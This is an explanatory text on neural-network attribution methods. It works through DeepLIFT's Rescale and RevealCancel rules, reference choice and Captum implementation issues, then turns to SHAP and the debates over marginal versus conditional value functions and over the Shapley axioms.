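The Rescale rule can give all the credit to one feature when two are needed. The network

o = i1 − ReLU(i1 − i2)

computes the smaller of its two inputs, min(i1, i2). If i1 is larger, the ReLU subtracts the excess, and if i2 is larger, the ReLU is 0 and the output is i1. Let i1 = 3 and i2 = 2, with a reference of zero for both. Write h1 = i1 − i2 and h2 = ReLU(h1). For the actual input, h1 = 1, h2 = 1 and o = 2. For the reference all three are 0, so the attributions must sum to 2.

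The Linear rule gives i1 a contribution of 3 to h1 and i2 a contribution of −2. The Rescale multiplier of the ReLU is 1/1 = 1, so the contributions to h2 are also 3 and −2. The output is i1 − h2, so i1 contributes 3 directly and −3 through h2, for a total of 0, while i2 contributes −(−2) = 2 through h2.

But the output would fall to 0 if i1 were 0. The Rescale scores don't reflect this because they are calculated as if i2 would reduce h2 by 2 in any case, when i2 can only reduce h2 because i1 has raised it. The scores are also unstable when the inputs are nearly equal. With i2 = 2, the scores for i1 and i2 are 0 and 2 at i1 = 2.01, but 1.99 and 0 at i1 = 1.99.

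Shrikumar and colleagues designed a third rule, RevealCancel, for such cases. It splits the change in a unit's input into a positive part Δz⁺, the sum of all the positive contributions, and a negative part Δz⁻. It then measures what each part does to the output both with and without the other part, and averages the two effects:

Δy⁺ = ½[f(z⁰ + Δz⁺) − f(z⁰)] + ½[f(z⁰ + Δz⁻ + Δz⁺) − f(z⁰ + Δz⁻)]

Δy⁻ = ½[f(z⁰ + Δz⁻) − f(z⁰)] + ½[f(z⁰ + Δz⁺ + Δz⁻) − f(z⁰ + Δz⁺)]

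In the example, the positive part of the change in h1 is 3 and the negative part is −2. The reference value is 0, so

Δh2⁺ = ½[ReLU(3) − ReLU(0)] + ½[ReLU(1) − ReLU(−2)] = ½·3 + ½·1 = 2

Δh2⁻ = ½[ReLU(−2) − ReLU(0)] + ½[ReLU(1) − ReLU(3)] = 0 + ½·(−2) = −1.

The two parts add up to 1, the total change in h2, as they should. The multiplier is now 2/3 for the positive part and (−1)/(−2) = 1/2 for the negative part.

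| Step | Rescale | RevealCancel |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of i1 to h1 | 3 | 3 |
| Contribution of i2 to h1 | −2 | −2 |
| Multiplier for i1 at the ReLU | 1 | 2/3 |
| Multiplier for i2 at the ReLU | 1 | 1/2 |
| Contribution of i1 to h2 | 3 | 2 |
| Contribution of i2 to h2 | −2 | −1 |
| Attribution of i1 | 3 − 3 = 0 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Attribution of i2 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

The RevealCancel scores of 1 and 1 are also the exact Shapley values. If we set i1 to its actual value first, the output stays at min(3, 0) = 0, and setting i2 then raises it by 2. In the opposite order, i2 adds 0 and i1 adds 2, so each input adds 1 on average.

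This match isn't guaranteed, because RevealCancel averages over two groups of contributions rather than over all orders of the individual features. In the saturated network at i1 = 2 and i2 = 1, both contributions to the ReLU's input are negative, so they fall into the same group. RevealCancel divides the group's effect in proportion to the size of each contribution, which gives 2/3 and 1/3. The Shapley values are 1/2 and 1/2, because either input alone saturates the unit.

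RevealCancel can also assign nonzero scores when a unit's output doesn't change. Suppose a ReLU has a reference input of −2, a positive part of 3 and a negative part of −2. Its actual input is then −1, so it outputs 0 for both the reference and the actual input, and Rescale gives every feature a contribution of 0. RevealCancel gives the positive part ½ and the negative part −½, because the positive part alone would have activated the unit. If inputs below the threshold are only noise, these scores are noise too, and Shrikumar and colleagues recommend Rescale for such units.

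### Choosing the reference input

DeepLIFT's attributions explain the difference between two predictions, so they depend on the reference input the analyst chooses. Suppose a network predicts a patient's risk score as 0.1 × age + 0.5 × previous hospital admissions. For a patient aged 50 with three admissions, a reference of zeros gives age an attribution of 5 and admissions an attribution of 1.5. If the reference is instead the average patient, aged 48 with one admission, the attributions are 0.2 for age and 1 for admissions. The ranking reverses although the patient and the network are the same. The reference of zeros represents a newborn with no previous admissions, which is unlikely to be a useful comparison for a doctor who treats adults.

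Captum, an open-source library that implements DeepLIFT for the PyTorch software, uses zeros if the analyst doesn't supply a reference, so an analyst can compare a prediction with the one for all zeros by accident. Zeros are a reasonable reference if the columns have been rescaled so that their average is zero, but often not otherwise.

A reference made of feature averages is unrealistic when features are categories. If 30% of patients smoke, the reference has a smoking value of 0.3, which no row in the training data has. Permutation can create unrealistic rows too. Using real rows as references avoids this problem, and averaging the attributions over many of them leads to Deep SHAP, which estimates SHAP values. Sarpong and Commey also list structured references for particular kinds of data, such as a blurred copy of an image, and argue that a study should always report its reference along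 with its scores.

For DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues tried two references. A network usually receives each position of a sequence as four numbers, one for each of the letters A, C, G and T, with a 1 for the letter that is present and 0 for the rest. For the first reference, they replaced these numbers with the background frequencies of the letters, for example 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. For the second, they shuffled the letters of the sequence into a random order. Comparing the original with a shuffled copy shows what the order of the letters contributes beyond their frequencies. A single shuffle can create a meaningful pattern by chance, so they averaged the scores over several shuffles.

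With a single reference, a feature that equals its reference value scores zero, because its attribution is a multiplier times a difference of zero. This is a problem when the reference value is informative. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for attribution methods, gives the example of a network that predicts heart conditions from heart rate. A heart rate of 0 means that the heart has stopped, but with a reference of 0 it gets no attribution. A reference of 70 beats per minute would allow it a nonzero attribution. Similarly, a 3 differs from an 8 partly in the gap on its left side, but with an all-black reference the black pixels in that gap always score zero.

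### Explaining the logit instead of the probability

A classification network usually computes a score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities in its last step. With two classes, a sigmoid function maps a single logit to a value between 0 and 1. With more classes, the softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials.

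Shrikumar and colleagues recommend explaining the logit rather than the probability, because the limited range of probabilities distorts comparisons between inputs. Suppose the logit is x1 + x2 and the reference input is x1 = x2 = 0, where the probability is 0.5. At x1 = 50 and x2 = 0, the probability is almost exactly 1, so x1 gets an attribution of 0.5 and x2 gets 0. At x1 = x2 = 100, the probability is still almost 1, and each input gets 0.25. Between the two cases, x1's contribution to the logit doubles from 50 to 100, but its attribution for the probability halves.

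With several classes, a feature's effect on one class's probability depends on its contributions to all the logits, because softmax depends only on the differences between them. A feature that adds 5 to every logit, for example, doesn't change the probabilities. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore subtract a feature's average contribution over all the classes from its contribution to each class, which gives this feature 0 for every class. A feature that contributes 6, 3 and 0 to the logits of three classes has normalized contributions of 3, 0 and −3.

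Lee and colleagues found that Captum subtracted the average in explanations of the softmax output, where this normalization doesn't belong, and omitted it in explanations of the logits, where it is needed. They detected the error with a hand-built classifier in which some features add the same amount to every logit and so can't affect the prediction. They measured mask error, the average squared attribution of these irrelevant features, which is 0 for a perfect method.

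| What DeepLIFT explained | Mask error |
|---|---|
| Softmax output, Captum's default at the time | 62.9 (standard deviation 80.5 over five trials) |
| Logits | 0.991 |
| Logits, normalized | 0.000 |

The middle result is correct because the irrelevant features do change each individual logit, so an accurate explanation of one logit must give them some credit. The default result was both large and erratic. On networks that the team trained on the same kind of data, the default version had a mask error of only 0.002, so an analyst who checked it only on trained networks could easily have missed the problem.

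As of June 2026, Captum's source code no longer contains the faulty step, but the mask error for softmax outputs is still not zero. For a standard softmax layer, the code multiplies each feature's contribution to the class's logit by the change in the class's probability divided by the change in that logit. It doesn't use the feature's contributions to the other logits, so a feature that raises all the logits equally still gets a nonzero score. To avoid this, the analyst has to explain the logits instead and subtract the average over the classes. Captum doesn't do the subtraction automatically.

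### Two networks with the same function

DeepLIFT's rules apply to individual units, so the scores can depend on how a network computes its output as well as on what the output is. For inputs that are never negative, these two networks always make identical predictions:

- Network A: ReLU(x1 − x2 − 2)
- Network B: ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 2) − x2)

Both networks return 2 at x1 = 5 and x2 = 1, and both return 0 at the reference input, where x1 and x2 are zero. In network A, the input of the ReLU rises from −2 to 2 while its output rises from 0 to 2, so the Rescale multiplier is 2/4 = ½. The attributions are 2.5 for x1 and −0.5 for x2. In network B, the output of the inner ReLU rises from 0 to 3 as x1 rises from 0 to 5, which gives a multiplier of 3/5. The input and output of the outer ReLU both rise from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is 1. The attributions are 3 for x1 and −1 for x2. Both pairs of attributions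 satisfy completeness, so the scores alone give no reason to prefer one pair.

A method is implementation invariant if it always gives identical scores to networks that compute the same function. The example shows that DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule lacks this property, although Sarpong and Commey list it as implementation invariant. In *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) acknowledge that the method's speed comes with this drawback, which may be a reason to prefer other methods.

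The choice of software operations matters in the same way. Captum supports only the Rescale rule for ReLUs, so it gives 0 and 2 for min(3, 2) when a programmer writes it as i1 − ReLU(i1 − i2). But Captum has a separate rule for PyTorch's built-in minimum function, which averages over the two orders in which the inputs can change and gives 1 and 1.

An operation can also lack a rule. DeepLIFT software for PyTorch typically keeps a list of the nonlinear operations whose gradients it should replace, according to *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations* in the documentation of the genomics library tangermeme. If a network uses a nonlinear operation that isn't on the list, the software uses the ordinary gradient, and the saturation problem returns. Captum can report the gap between the sum of the attributions and the actual difference in predictions, which reveals many such failures.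 This check doesn't distinguish networks A and B, because the gap is zero for both.

### Relation to two other attribution methods

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is an older method that also works backward from the output, but it has no explicit reference. In its basic form, each unit divides its score among its inputs in proportion to each input multiplied by its weight. Ancona and colleagues prove that both this form of LRP and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule amount to computing gradients with the slope of each activation function f replaced by a ratio.

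| Method | Ratio used at each curve | Final multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | f(z) / z | by the feature's value |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | (f(z) − f(z⁰)) / (z − z⁰) | by the feature's difference from reference |

The two methods coincide when the reference is zero, the network has no constant terms, and every activation function passes through the origin, because z⁰ and f(z⁰) are then zero throughout the network. With ReLUs, both methods then also equal gradient × input, because ReLU(z)/z equals the slope of the ReLU. This is why Rescale did no better than a plain gradient on the min example. DeepLIFT's advantage with ReLUs depends on constant terms, such as the 1 in the saturated network, or on a nonzero reference.

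The methods differ sharply for a sigmoid, which equals 0.5 at zero. At z = 0.01, LRP's ratio is about 50, while DeepLIFT's ratio with z⁰ = 0 is about 0.25, close to the true slope. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP did not give meaningful scores for networks with sigmoids.

Integrated gradients also uses a reference. It moves the input in a straight line from the reference to its actual value, averages each feature's gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the feature's difference from reference. Because it uses only gradients of the whole function, it is implementation invariant. For both network A and network B above, the ReLU is active on the second half of the line, so the average gradients are ½ and −½ and the attributions are 2.5 and −0.5. The Rescale rule instead averages the slope of each curve separately and multiplies the averages. Its result agrees with integrated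 gradients for network A, which has one curve, but not for network B, which has two in sequence. This is because a product of averages generally differs from the average of a product.

The difference between integrated gradients and Rescale is often small in practice. Ancona and colleagues compared them on image and text classifiers. For each of about a thousand inputs per dataset, they set random groups of features to zero and checked how strongly the sum of the group's attributions correlated with the change in the output. The two methods gave very similar results except on a text network with LSTM units, which multiply signals together.

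The original form of the Rescale rule doesn't handle multiplication correctly. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x1 − 1) · ReLU(x2), with x1 = 3, x2 = 2 and a reference of zero. The output is 2 × 2 = 4. But if DeepLIFT treats each factor as a fixed weight on the other, each input gets an attribution of 4, and the total is 8 rather than 4. The current version of Captum splits the effect of a product evenly between its factors in this case, so each input gets 2. It has a similar rule for products of matrices, which are central to transformers, the networks behind most language models.

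Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje compared speed and accuracy on a network that recognizes handwritten digits. They attributed the output to hidden units instead of pixels, reset the 10% of units in a layer that differed most from their reference values, and compared the change in output with the sum of those units' scores. In the second layer, the average error was 255.1 for Rescale, 255.7 for integrated gradients with 100 steps, and 145.7 for DeepLIFT's default settings at the time, which use RevealCancel in part of the network. Rescale took 14 seconds and integrated gradients took 1,083 seconds, although the team noted that better batching would have narrowed the gap.

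### The experiments of 2017

Shrikumar and colleagues tested DeepLIFT against the gradient methods of the time in two experiments. The first used MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, and a network that classified 99.2% of the test images correctly. The task was to turn one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3, by erasing pixels. For each pixel, they subtracted its score for the target digit from its score for the original digit. They erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 pixels, or 20% of the image. They then measured how far this shifted the network's log-odds between the two digits, which is the difference between their logits, toward the target digit.

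In tests on 1,000 images per original digit, DeepLIFT with RevealCancel produced the largest shifts. Using Rescale in some layers made the results worse. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient × input, so the team suggested that saturation is uncommon in networks trained on MNIST. If so, RevealCancel's advantage came from how it treats canceling inputs, not from handling saturation, the problem that had motivated DeepLIFT. The test suits methods with a black reference, because erasing a pixel makes it black. It measures how well the scores predict this network's response to erased pixels, and the team didn't retrain the network on the altered images.

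The second experiment simulated a problem from genomics. Proteins that regulate genes bind to short patterns in DNA, called motifs, and biologists want to know which motifs a network has learned to detect. The team generated random sequences of 200 letters and inserted up to three copies of the motifs for two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1. A quarter of the sequences contained both motifs, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1, and a quarter neither. One network learned to predict whether each sequence contained both motifs, whether it contained GATA1, and whether it contained TAL1.

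The team had inserted the motifs, so it knew what scores a good method should give. TAL1 motifs should score high for the TAL1 question and low for the GATA1 question, and close matches to a motif should score higher than weak ones. For the question about both motifs, each should score high, and even higher when the other is present.

- Guided backpropagation, a variant of gradients that discards negative signals, gave TAL1 motifs positive scores for the GATA1 question. For the question about both motifs, its scores were no higher when both were present.
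- Gradient × input and guided backpropagation jumped suddenly once a match reached a certain strength and then hardly distinguished between stronger matches, so some weak matches got very high scores. This is the same jump as in the ReLU(x − 10) example.
- Gradient × input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with Rescale sometimes gave a strong TAL1 match a score of zero or less for the question about both motifs, even though both were present. With RevealCancel, this never happened.

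The last failure resembles the min example, because a sequence counts as containing both motifs only if the weaker signal is strong enough. The simulation determines which motifs matter for the labels, but not how the network combines them, so a low score could be an accurate description of the network. That is unlikely here, because RevealCancel found the missing motifs in the same network.

RevealCancel on every layer also produced noisy scores in this experiment. The best combination was Rescale on the convolutional layers, which scan the sequence for short patterns, and RevealCancel on the final layer, which combines what they detect. The team reasoned that a pattern detector that stays inactive has probably received only noise, and Rescale gives that noise no credit. By 2018 this combination was the default in their software.

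## SHAP: sharing a prediction among features with Shapley values

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, extends the averaging in DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule from two groups of contributions to individual features. It adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages each feature's contribution. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases the method on the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley defined in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its members.

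### The Shapley value

A value function v assigns a number to every set S of features. To explain one prediction, v(S) is what the network predicts when only the features in S are known. When feature j joins the set, the value changes by v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S). The size of this change usually depends on which features are already in S, so the Shapley value averages it over all the orders in which the p features can join:

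φj = Σ [ |S|! · (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S of features that don't contain j, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. With three features, this share is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set of one other feature, and 1/3 for the set of both others.

Suppose a network predicts the price of a house, in thousands of dollars, from its floor area and location.

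| Known features | Predicted price |
|---|---|
| None | 200 |
| Floor area | 260 |
| Location | 220 |
| Both | 320 |

Floor area adds 60 if it joins first and 100 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 80. Location adds 20 or 60, so its Shapley value is 40. Together they account for the full difference of 120 between this prediction and the average one. On their own, the features add 60 and 20. The remaining 40 comes from their interaction, and the Shapley values split it equally.

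### The properties that single it out

Shapley proved that his formula is the only one with all of the following properties.

- **Efficiency.** The scores add up to the value of the full set minus the value of the empty set. For a single prediction, this is completeness.
- **Symmetry.** Two features get equal scores if they add the same amount to every set that contains neither of them.
- **Dummy.** A feature gets zero if it adds nothing to any set.
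- **Additivity.** If a value function is the sum of two others, each feature's score is the sum of its scores for those two. For example, the attributions for an average of two networks must be the average of their attributions.

Lundberg and Lee use a different list of requirements: completeness, zero attribution for missing features, and consistency. Consistency means that if a network changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every set of other features, that feature's attribution must not fall. Their 2016 paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, included symmetry, but in 2017 they argued that it was redundant.

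Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show that Lundberg and Lee's three requirements do not uniquely determine the Shapley values. Their counterexample is a network that multiplies three features, which all equal 1 in the input but are almost always 0 in the data. Suppose we always add the features in the order x1, x2, x3 and credit each with how much it changes the prediction. The third feature then gets almost the whole prediction and the other two get almost nothing. This rule meets all three requirements, but the Shapley values are about 1/3 each. Symmetry is therefore needed to rule out a fixed order.

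Additivity is harder to justify. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) cites a game theory textbook that calls it "mathematically convenient". Without additivity, we could give zero to features that add nothing to any set and divide the total equally among the rest. Floor area and location would then get 60 each.

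Kumar and colleagues show that the Shapley value itself divides credit this crudely when a network multiplies independent features that average zero. If x1 = 10 and x2 = 0.1, the prediction is 1 and each feature gets ½. Equal shares are reasonable for a comparison with the average, because replacing either feature with its average of zero makes the prediction zero. But they don't show how sensitive the prediction is to small changes in each feature. Raising x2 by 0.1 doubles the prediction, while raising x1 by 0.1 increases it by only 1%.

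Even the sign of a score can mislead someone who wants to change a prediction. Another of their examples is a model with one feature, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The average prediction is 0, so a person with x = 1 gets a prediction of 2 and an attribution of +2. That person might conclude that increasing x would raise the prediction further, but any change in x lowers it.

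### Drop-column loss as a single term

The value function v(S) can also be the fall in test loss when a network trained only on the features in S replaces a prediction that uses no features. Then v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) is the rise in test loss when we drop feature j and retrain the network on S alone. Verdinelli and Wasserman point out that the Shapley value is therefore a weighted average of drop-column losses, one for each subset S of the other features. Ordinary drop-column loss is the term in which S contains all the other features, and its weight is 1/p.

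The table shows all the terms for X1 in the three-feature example, where Y = 2·X1 + 1.5·X2 + noise and X3 is correlated with X1 (ρ = 0.8). The values hold if every network reaches the best possible prediction.

| Features already present | Fall in loss from adding X1 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1/3 |
| X2 | 4 | 1/6 |
| X3 | 1.44 | 1/6 |
| X2 and X3 (drop-column loss) | 1.44 | 1/3 |

The weighted average is 2.72. Adding X3 lowers the loss by 2.56 if it joins before X1 and by 0 if it joins after, so its Shapley value is 1.28 even though its drop-column loss is 0. The dummy property doesn't prevent this, because it requires a zero score only for features that add nothing to any set. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) raises the same objection to Shapley values of this kind.

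Training a separate network on every subset of p features requires 2^p networks, more than a million for 20 features. SHAP avoids this by keeping one trained network and changing its inputs.

### What the network predicts when features are unknown

The properties determine how to average the value function, but not which value function to use. A network needs a number for every input, so the analyst has to decide which values to enter for the unknown features. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that this freedom makes the uniqueness result meaningless in practice, since many published methods compute Shapley values but give very different attributions.

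Marginal SHAP draws the unknown features from the background data without regard to the known ones, while conditional SHAP draws them from cases that share the known values. In the three-feature example, the best network is f(x) = 2·x1 + 1.5·x2. All the features average zero, so v is 0 when nothing is known. X2 is independent of the others, so it adds 1.5·x2 under both versions regardless of when it becomes known, and the two versions can differ only in the credit they give X1 and X3.

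With marginal SHAP, fixing X3 at x3 doesn't change the values we draw for X1, and the network's output doesn't depend on X3. X3 therefore adds 0 in every order, and X1 adds 2·x1.

With conditional SHAP, learning x3 changes what we expect of X1, because X1 averages ρ·x3 among cases with X3 = x3. If X3 joins first, it moves the expected prediction from 0 to 2ρ·x3, and X1 then adds the remaining 2·x1 − 2ρ·x3. If X1 joins first, it adds 2·x1 and X3 adds nothing. Each happens in half of all orders, so

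attribution of X3 = ½ · 2ρ·x3 + ½ · 0 = ρ·x3

attribution of X1 = ½ · (2·x1 − 2ρ·x3) + ½ · 2·x1 = 2·x1 − ρ·x3.

The two attributions still add up to 2·x1, but X3 now gets part of that total. At x1 = 0 and x3 = 2, with ρ = 0.8, X3 gets 1.6 because a high x3 suggests a high x1, and X1 gets −1.6 because the actual x1 is lower than x3 suggests. Marginal SHAP gives both features 0 for this input. The two versions agree for every input only if ρ = 0.

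Two other value functions are common. One sets the unknown features to a fixed reference input, as DeepLIFT does. The other uses the prediction of a new network trained only on the known features. The table compares all four value functions at x1 = x2 = x3 = 1, with ρ = 0.8 and a reference of zeros.

| Value function | What v(S) is | X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | Prediction with the other features set to the reference | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
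| Marginal SHAP | Average prediction with the other features drawn regardless of the known ones | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Conditional SHAP | Average prediction among cases with the same known values | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Retraining | Best prediction by a network trained only on S | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

The first two agree here because the network is linear and each feature's reference value is its average. In general they differ, and the analyst can choose the reference to limit which features receive credit. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change. If the reference has the applicant's own age, age gets an attribution of zero, and only features that the applicant can influence share the credit.

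Fixing the reference doesn't make the Shapley value the only reasonable choice either. Integrated gradients satisfies the same four properties but can give different scores. For (x1 + x2)³ with inputs 5 and 1 and a reference of zeros, it gives 180 and 36, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that further requirements separate the two methods. For example, integrated gradients, unlike the Shapley value, divides credit in proportion to the inputs when the output depends only on their sum.

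The last two rows of the table agree because the network is the best possible one, so its average prediction among cases with the same known values is also the best possible prediction from those values. The rows can differ for an imperfect network, because conditional SHAP includes that network's errors and retraining produces new networks with their own errors.

de Marchi, Kosorok and de Marchi (2024), in *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models*, argue that only retraining is guaranteed to separate the features that generate the outcome from those that one model happens to use. They reason that replacing a feature's values in a fixed network always raises the loss if the network uses the feature. Conditional permutation, described in the section on drop-column loss, is a counterexample. Nor does retraining alone solve the problem for Shapley values, since X3 gets credit in the last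 row as well.

### The dispute over marginal and conditional SHAP

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version. That version is hard to compute, so they approximated it by assuming that the features are independent, which gives the marginal version. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that SHAP should have been defined with the marginal version.

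Their causal argument concerns only the computer program. They distinguish a person's actual features from the numbers entered into the network. Those numbers cause the output, whatever the causal relationships in the world. To find the effect of entering a particular number for one feature, we should set that input and leave the others as they would otherwise have been. This gives the marginal average. The conditional average also changes the other inputs, so it mixes in their effects.

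In the simplest example, a network returns x1 and ignores x2. The two features are always equal, with 0 and 1 equally likely. When both are 1, the prediction is ½ above its average. Marginal SHAP attributes all of this difference to x1, while conditional SHAP attributes ¼ to each feature.

Janzing and colleagues also tested both versions on linear models with up to ten features and found much smaller errors for marginal SHAP. But they defined the correct attribution as the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average, which is exactly what marginal SHAP computes for a linear model, so the experiments can't show which definition is right.

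Sundararajan and Najmi reach a similar conclusion about conditional SHAP. They trained a linear model on the records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but conditional SHAP gave nonzero attributions to the other seven. They warn that an auditor could wrongly conclude from such scores that a model uses a protected characteristic.

They also found a practical problem with estimating conditional averages directly from the data. If no other patient has exactly the same value of any feature, a single feature identifies the patient. Whichever feature comes first then gets the whole difference from the average, so all ten get equal attributions. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data was enough to cause this. Averaging over patients with similar values helps, but the attributions then depend on how similar the patients have to be. Better estimates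 of the conditional distribution can reduce this problem, but unused features would still get credit.

One argument for conditional SHAP is that marginal SHAP, like permutation, can feed the network inputs unlike any in the training data. Kumar and colleagues describe a table whose third column is the product of the first two. If we fix the first two values in a row and draw the third separately, it will almost certainly not be their product. They cite Slack and colleagues, who exploited this weakness by building models that discriminated on real cases but not on the artificial ones, so that SHAP made the models look fair.

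Marginal SHAP gives different attributions to the three networks from the first section, which compute A, B and ½A + ½B from duplicated columns. This is useful for someone who wants to know how each network works. Conditional SHAP gives all three the same attributions, which is useful for someone who wants to know about the data and regards the choice between the networks as an accident of training.

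Giving credit to unused features can also be useful. If a bank removes a protected characteristic from its model but keeps a close proxy for it, marginal SHAP gives the characteristic zero credit. Conditional SHAP can reveal the link between the two, although, as Chen and colleagues note, an analyst could also find it by checking the correlations between features.

Kumar and colleagues consider both versions seriously flawed. They object to conditional SHAP mainly because its attributions depend on which features the analyst lists. Suppose a network multiplies two independent features, A = 3 and B = 2, which both average zero. The prediction is 6, and conditional SHAP gives each feature 3. If the analyst adds a column C that duplicates B, the predictions don't change, but conditional SHAP now gives A 4 and gives B and C 1 each.

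The same dependence explains another of Sundararajan and Najmi's objections, that conditional SHAP violates additivity. In their example, they explain y² and x with one feature each and y² + x with both, so the attributions for the first two functions don't add up to those for the sum. If all three explanations include both features, the attributions do add up, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

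Chen and colleagues reply that neither version is right in general, and support this with two experiments. In the first, they trained a logistic regression on data from the lender LendingClub to predict which borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by SHAP value and set up to ten of them to their averages, one after another. The predicted odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This had to happen, because setting a feature to its average changes the log-odds of such a model by exactly the feature's marginal SHAP value. But the experiment does show that the applicant can use marginal SHAP to answer their question about the bank's model.

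The second experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukemia patients. The team picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response as their sum plus noise. They then trained a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. When they ranked the genes by the average size of their SHAP values, the conditional version found more of the 40 genes at every position in the list. It spread credit to correlated genes that the lasso had dropped, some of which were among the 40.

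But the team got similar results by applying marginal SHAP to an elastic net, a linear model that spreads weight over correlated features. Tuning and training this model took seconds, while calculating conditional SHAP took six hours. An analyst who wants to learn about the data may therefore do better by changing the model than by changing the value function. Both experiments used linear models, so they don't show how large either advantage would be for a neural network.

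Others have proposed value functions between the two. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) multiplies each prediction by how likely its input is in the data, so implausible inputs count for little. The attributions then explain the difference in this product rather than in the prediction. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses causal knowledge about the features. In the three-feature example, X3 gets ρ·x3 if it influences X1, as in conditional SHAP, but 0 if X1 influences X3 instead, because changing X3 would then not change X1.

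Researchers still don't agree on a standard version. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes conditional Shapley values as standard and leaves the marginal ones aside, while *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses "SHAP values" for the marginal version. If a study reports "SHAP values" without naming the value function, readers therefore can't tell what it measured.

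### Whether the axioms suit statistical importance

Verdinelli and Wasserman question the properties themselves. Their criticisms concern Shapley values for the reduction in loss, but several also apply to SHAP:

- The Shapley value depends on every subset of features. Most subsets predict badly, and it isn't clear why a network that nobody would use should affect a feature's importance.
- Efficiency forces importance to add up across features. When features interact, there may be no natural way to divide their joint effect.
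- Drop-column loss has a direct meaning, the rise in loss without the feature. A Shapley value of 7.2 has no comparably simple interpretation, and a score ten times as large doesn't mean that a feature is ten times as important.

They propose other requirements. A feature should score zero exactly when the best prediction doesn't depend on it, correlations between features should not affect the score, and in a linear model the score should be the squared coefficient. In the three-feature example, the scores would then be 4, 2.25 and 0. Neither the loss-based Shapley values of 2.72, 2.25 and 1.28 nor the drop-column losses of 1.44, 2.25 and 0 meet these requirements.

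Williamson and Feng, whom Verdinelli and Wasserman quote, defend the Shapley value with an example in which two duplicate features both predict the outcome. Drop-column loss gives both features zero, while the Shapley value gives them equal positive scores. Verdinelli and Wasserman accept this but doubt that the Shapley value solves the problem of correlation, because it also credits features like X3. The positive scores are more useful to an analyst looking for every feature that carries information, while the zeros are more useful to one who wants a short list without redundant features.

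The requirement that features like X3 score zero is also a weaker argument against Shapley's averaging than it may seem. For the best network in the example, the average squares of the marginal SHAP values are 4, 2.25 and 0, which are the scores that Verdinelli and Wasserman want. The credit for X3 therefore comes from the value function, not from the averaging. Verdinelli and Wasserman also object to additive scores and to averaging over all subsets, and those objections apply with any value function.

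### Irrelevant features that outscore relevant ones

Huang and Marques-Silva raised a different objection in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee that prediction, whatever values the other features take. Relevance in this sense depends only on the model and the input, whereas conditional relevance depends on the data. They found models in which relevant features have a SHAP value of zero while irrelevant features have nonzero values.

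*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives the example of a decision tree with two independent features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The tree returns 1 whenever x1 = 1. If x1 = 0, it returns −0.5 when x2 = 0 and 1.5 when x2 = 1. For the input x1 = x2 = 1, the prediction is 1, and x1 alone guarantees it whatever the value of x2.

| Known features | Average prediction |
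|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
| X1 | 1 |
| X2 | 1.25 |
| Both | 1 |

X1 raises the average prediction by 0.25 if it joins first and lowers it by 0.25 if it joins second, so its SHAP value is 0. X2 adds 0.5 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so its SHAP value is 0.25 and it gets all the credit. Marginal and conditional SHAP give the same values here because the features are independent. A fixed reference doesn't help either. With x1 = x2 = 0 as the reference, X1 gets 0.5 and X2 gets 1.

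Later papers extend the result. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such cases exist for yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that, with four or more variables, an irrelevant feature can have the largest score. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, present a continuous function with the same flaw, so the problem isn't limited to models whose outputs jump between a few values. These papers prove that such functions exist, but they don't establish how often trained networks behave this way.

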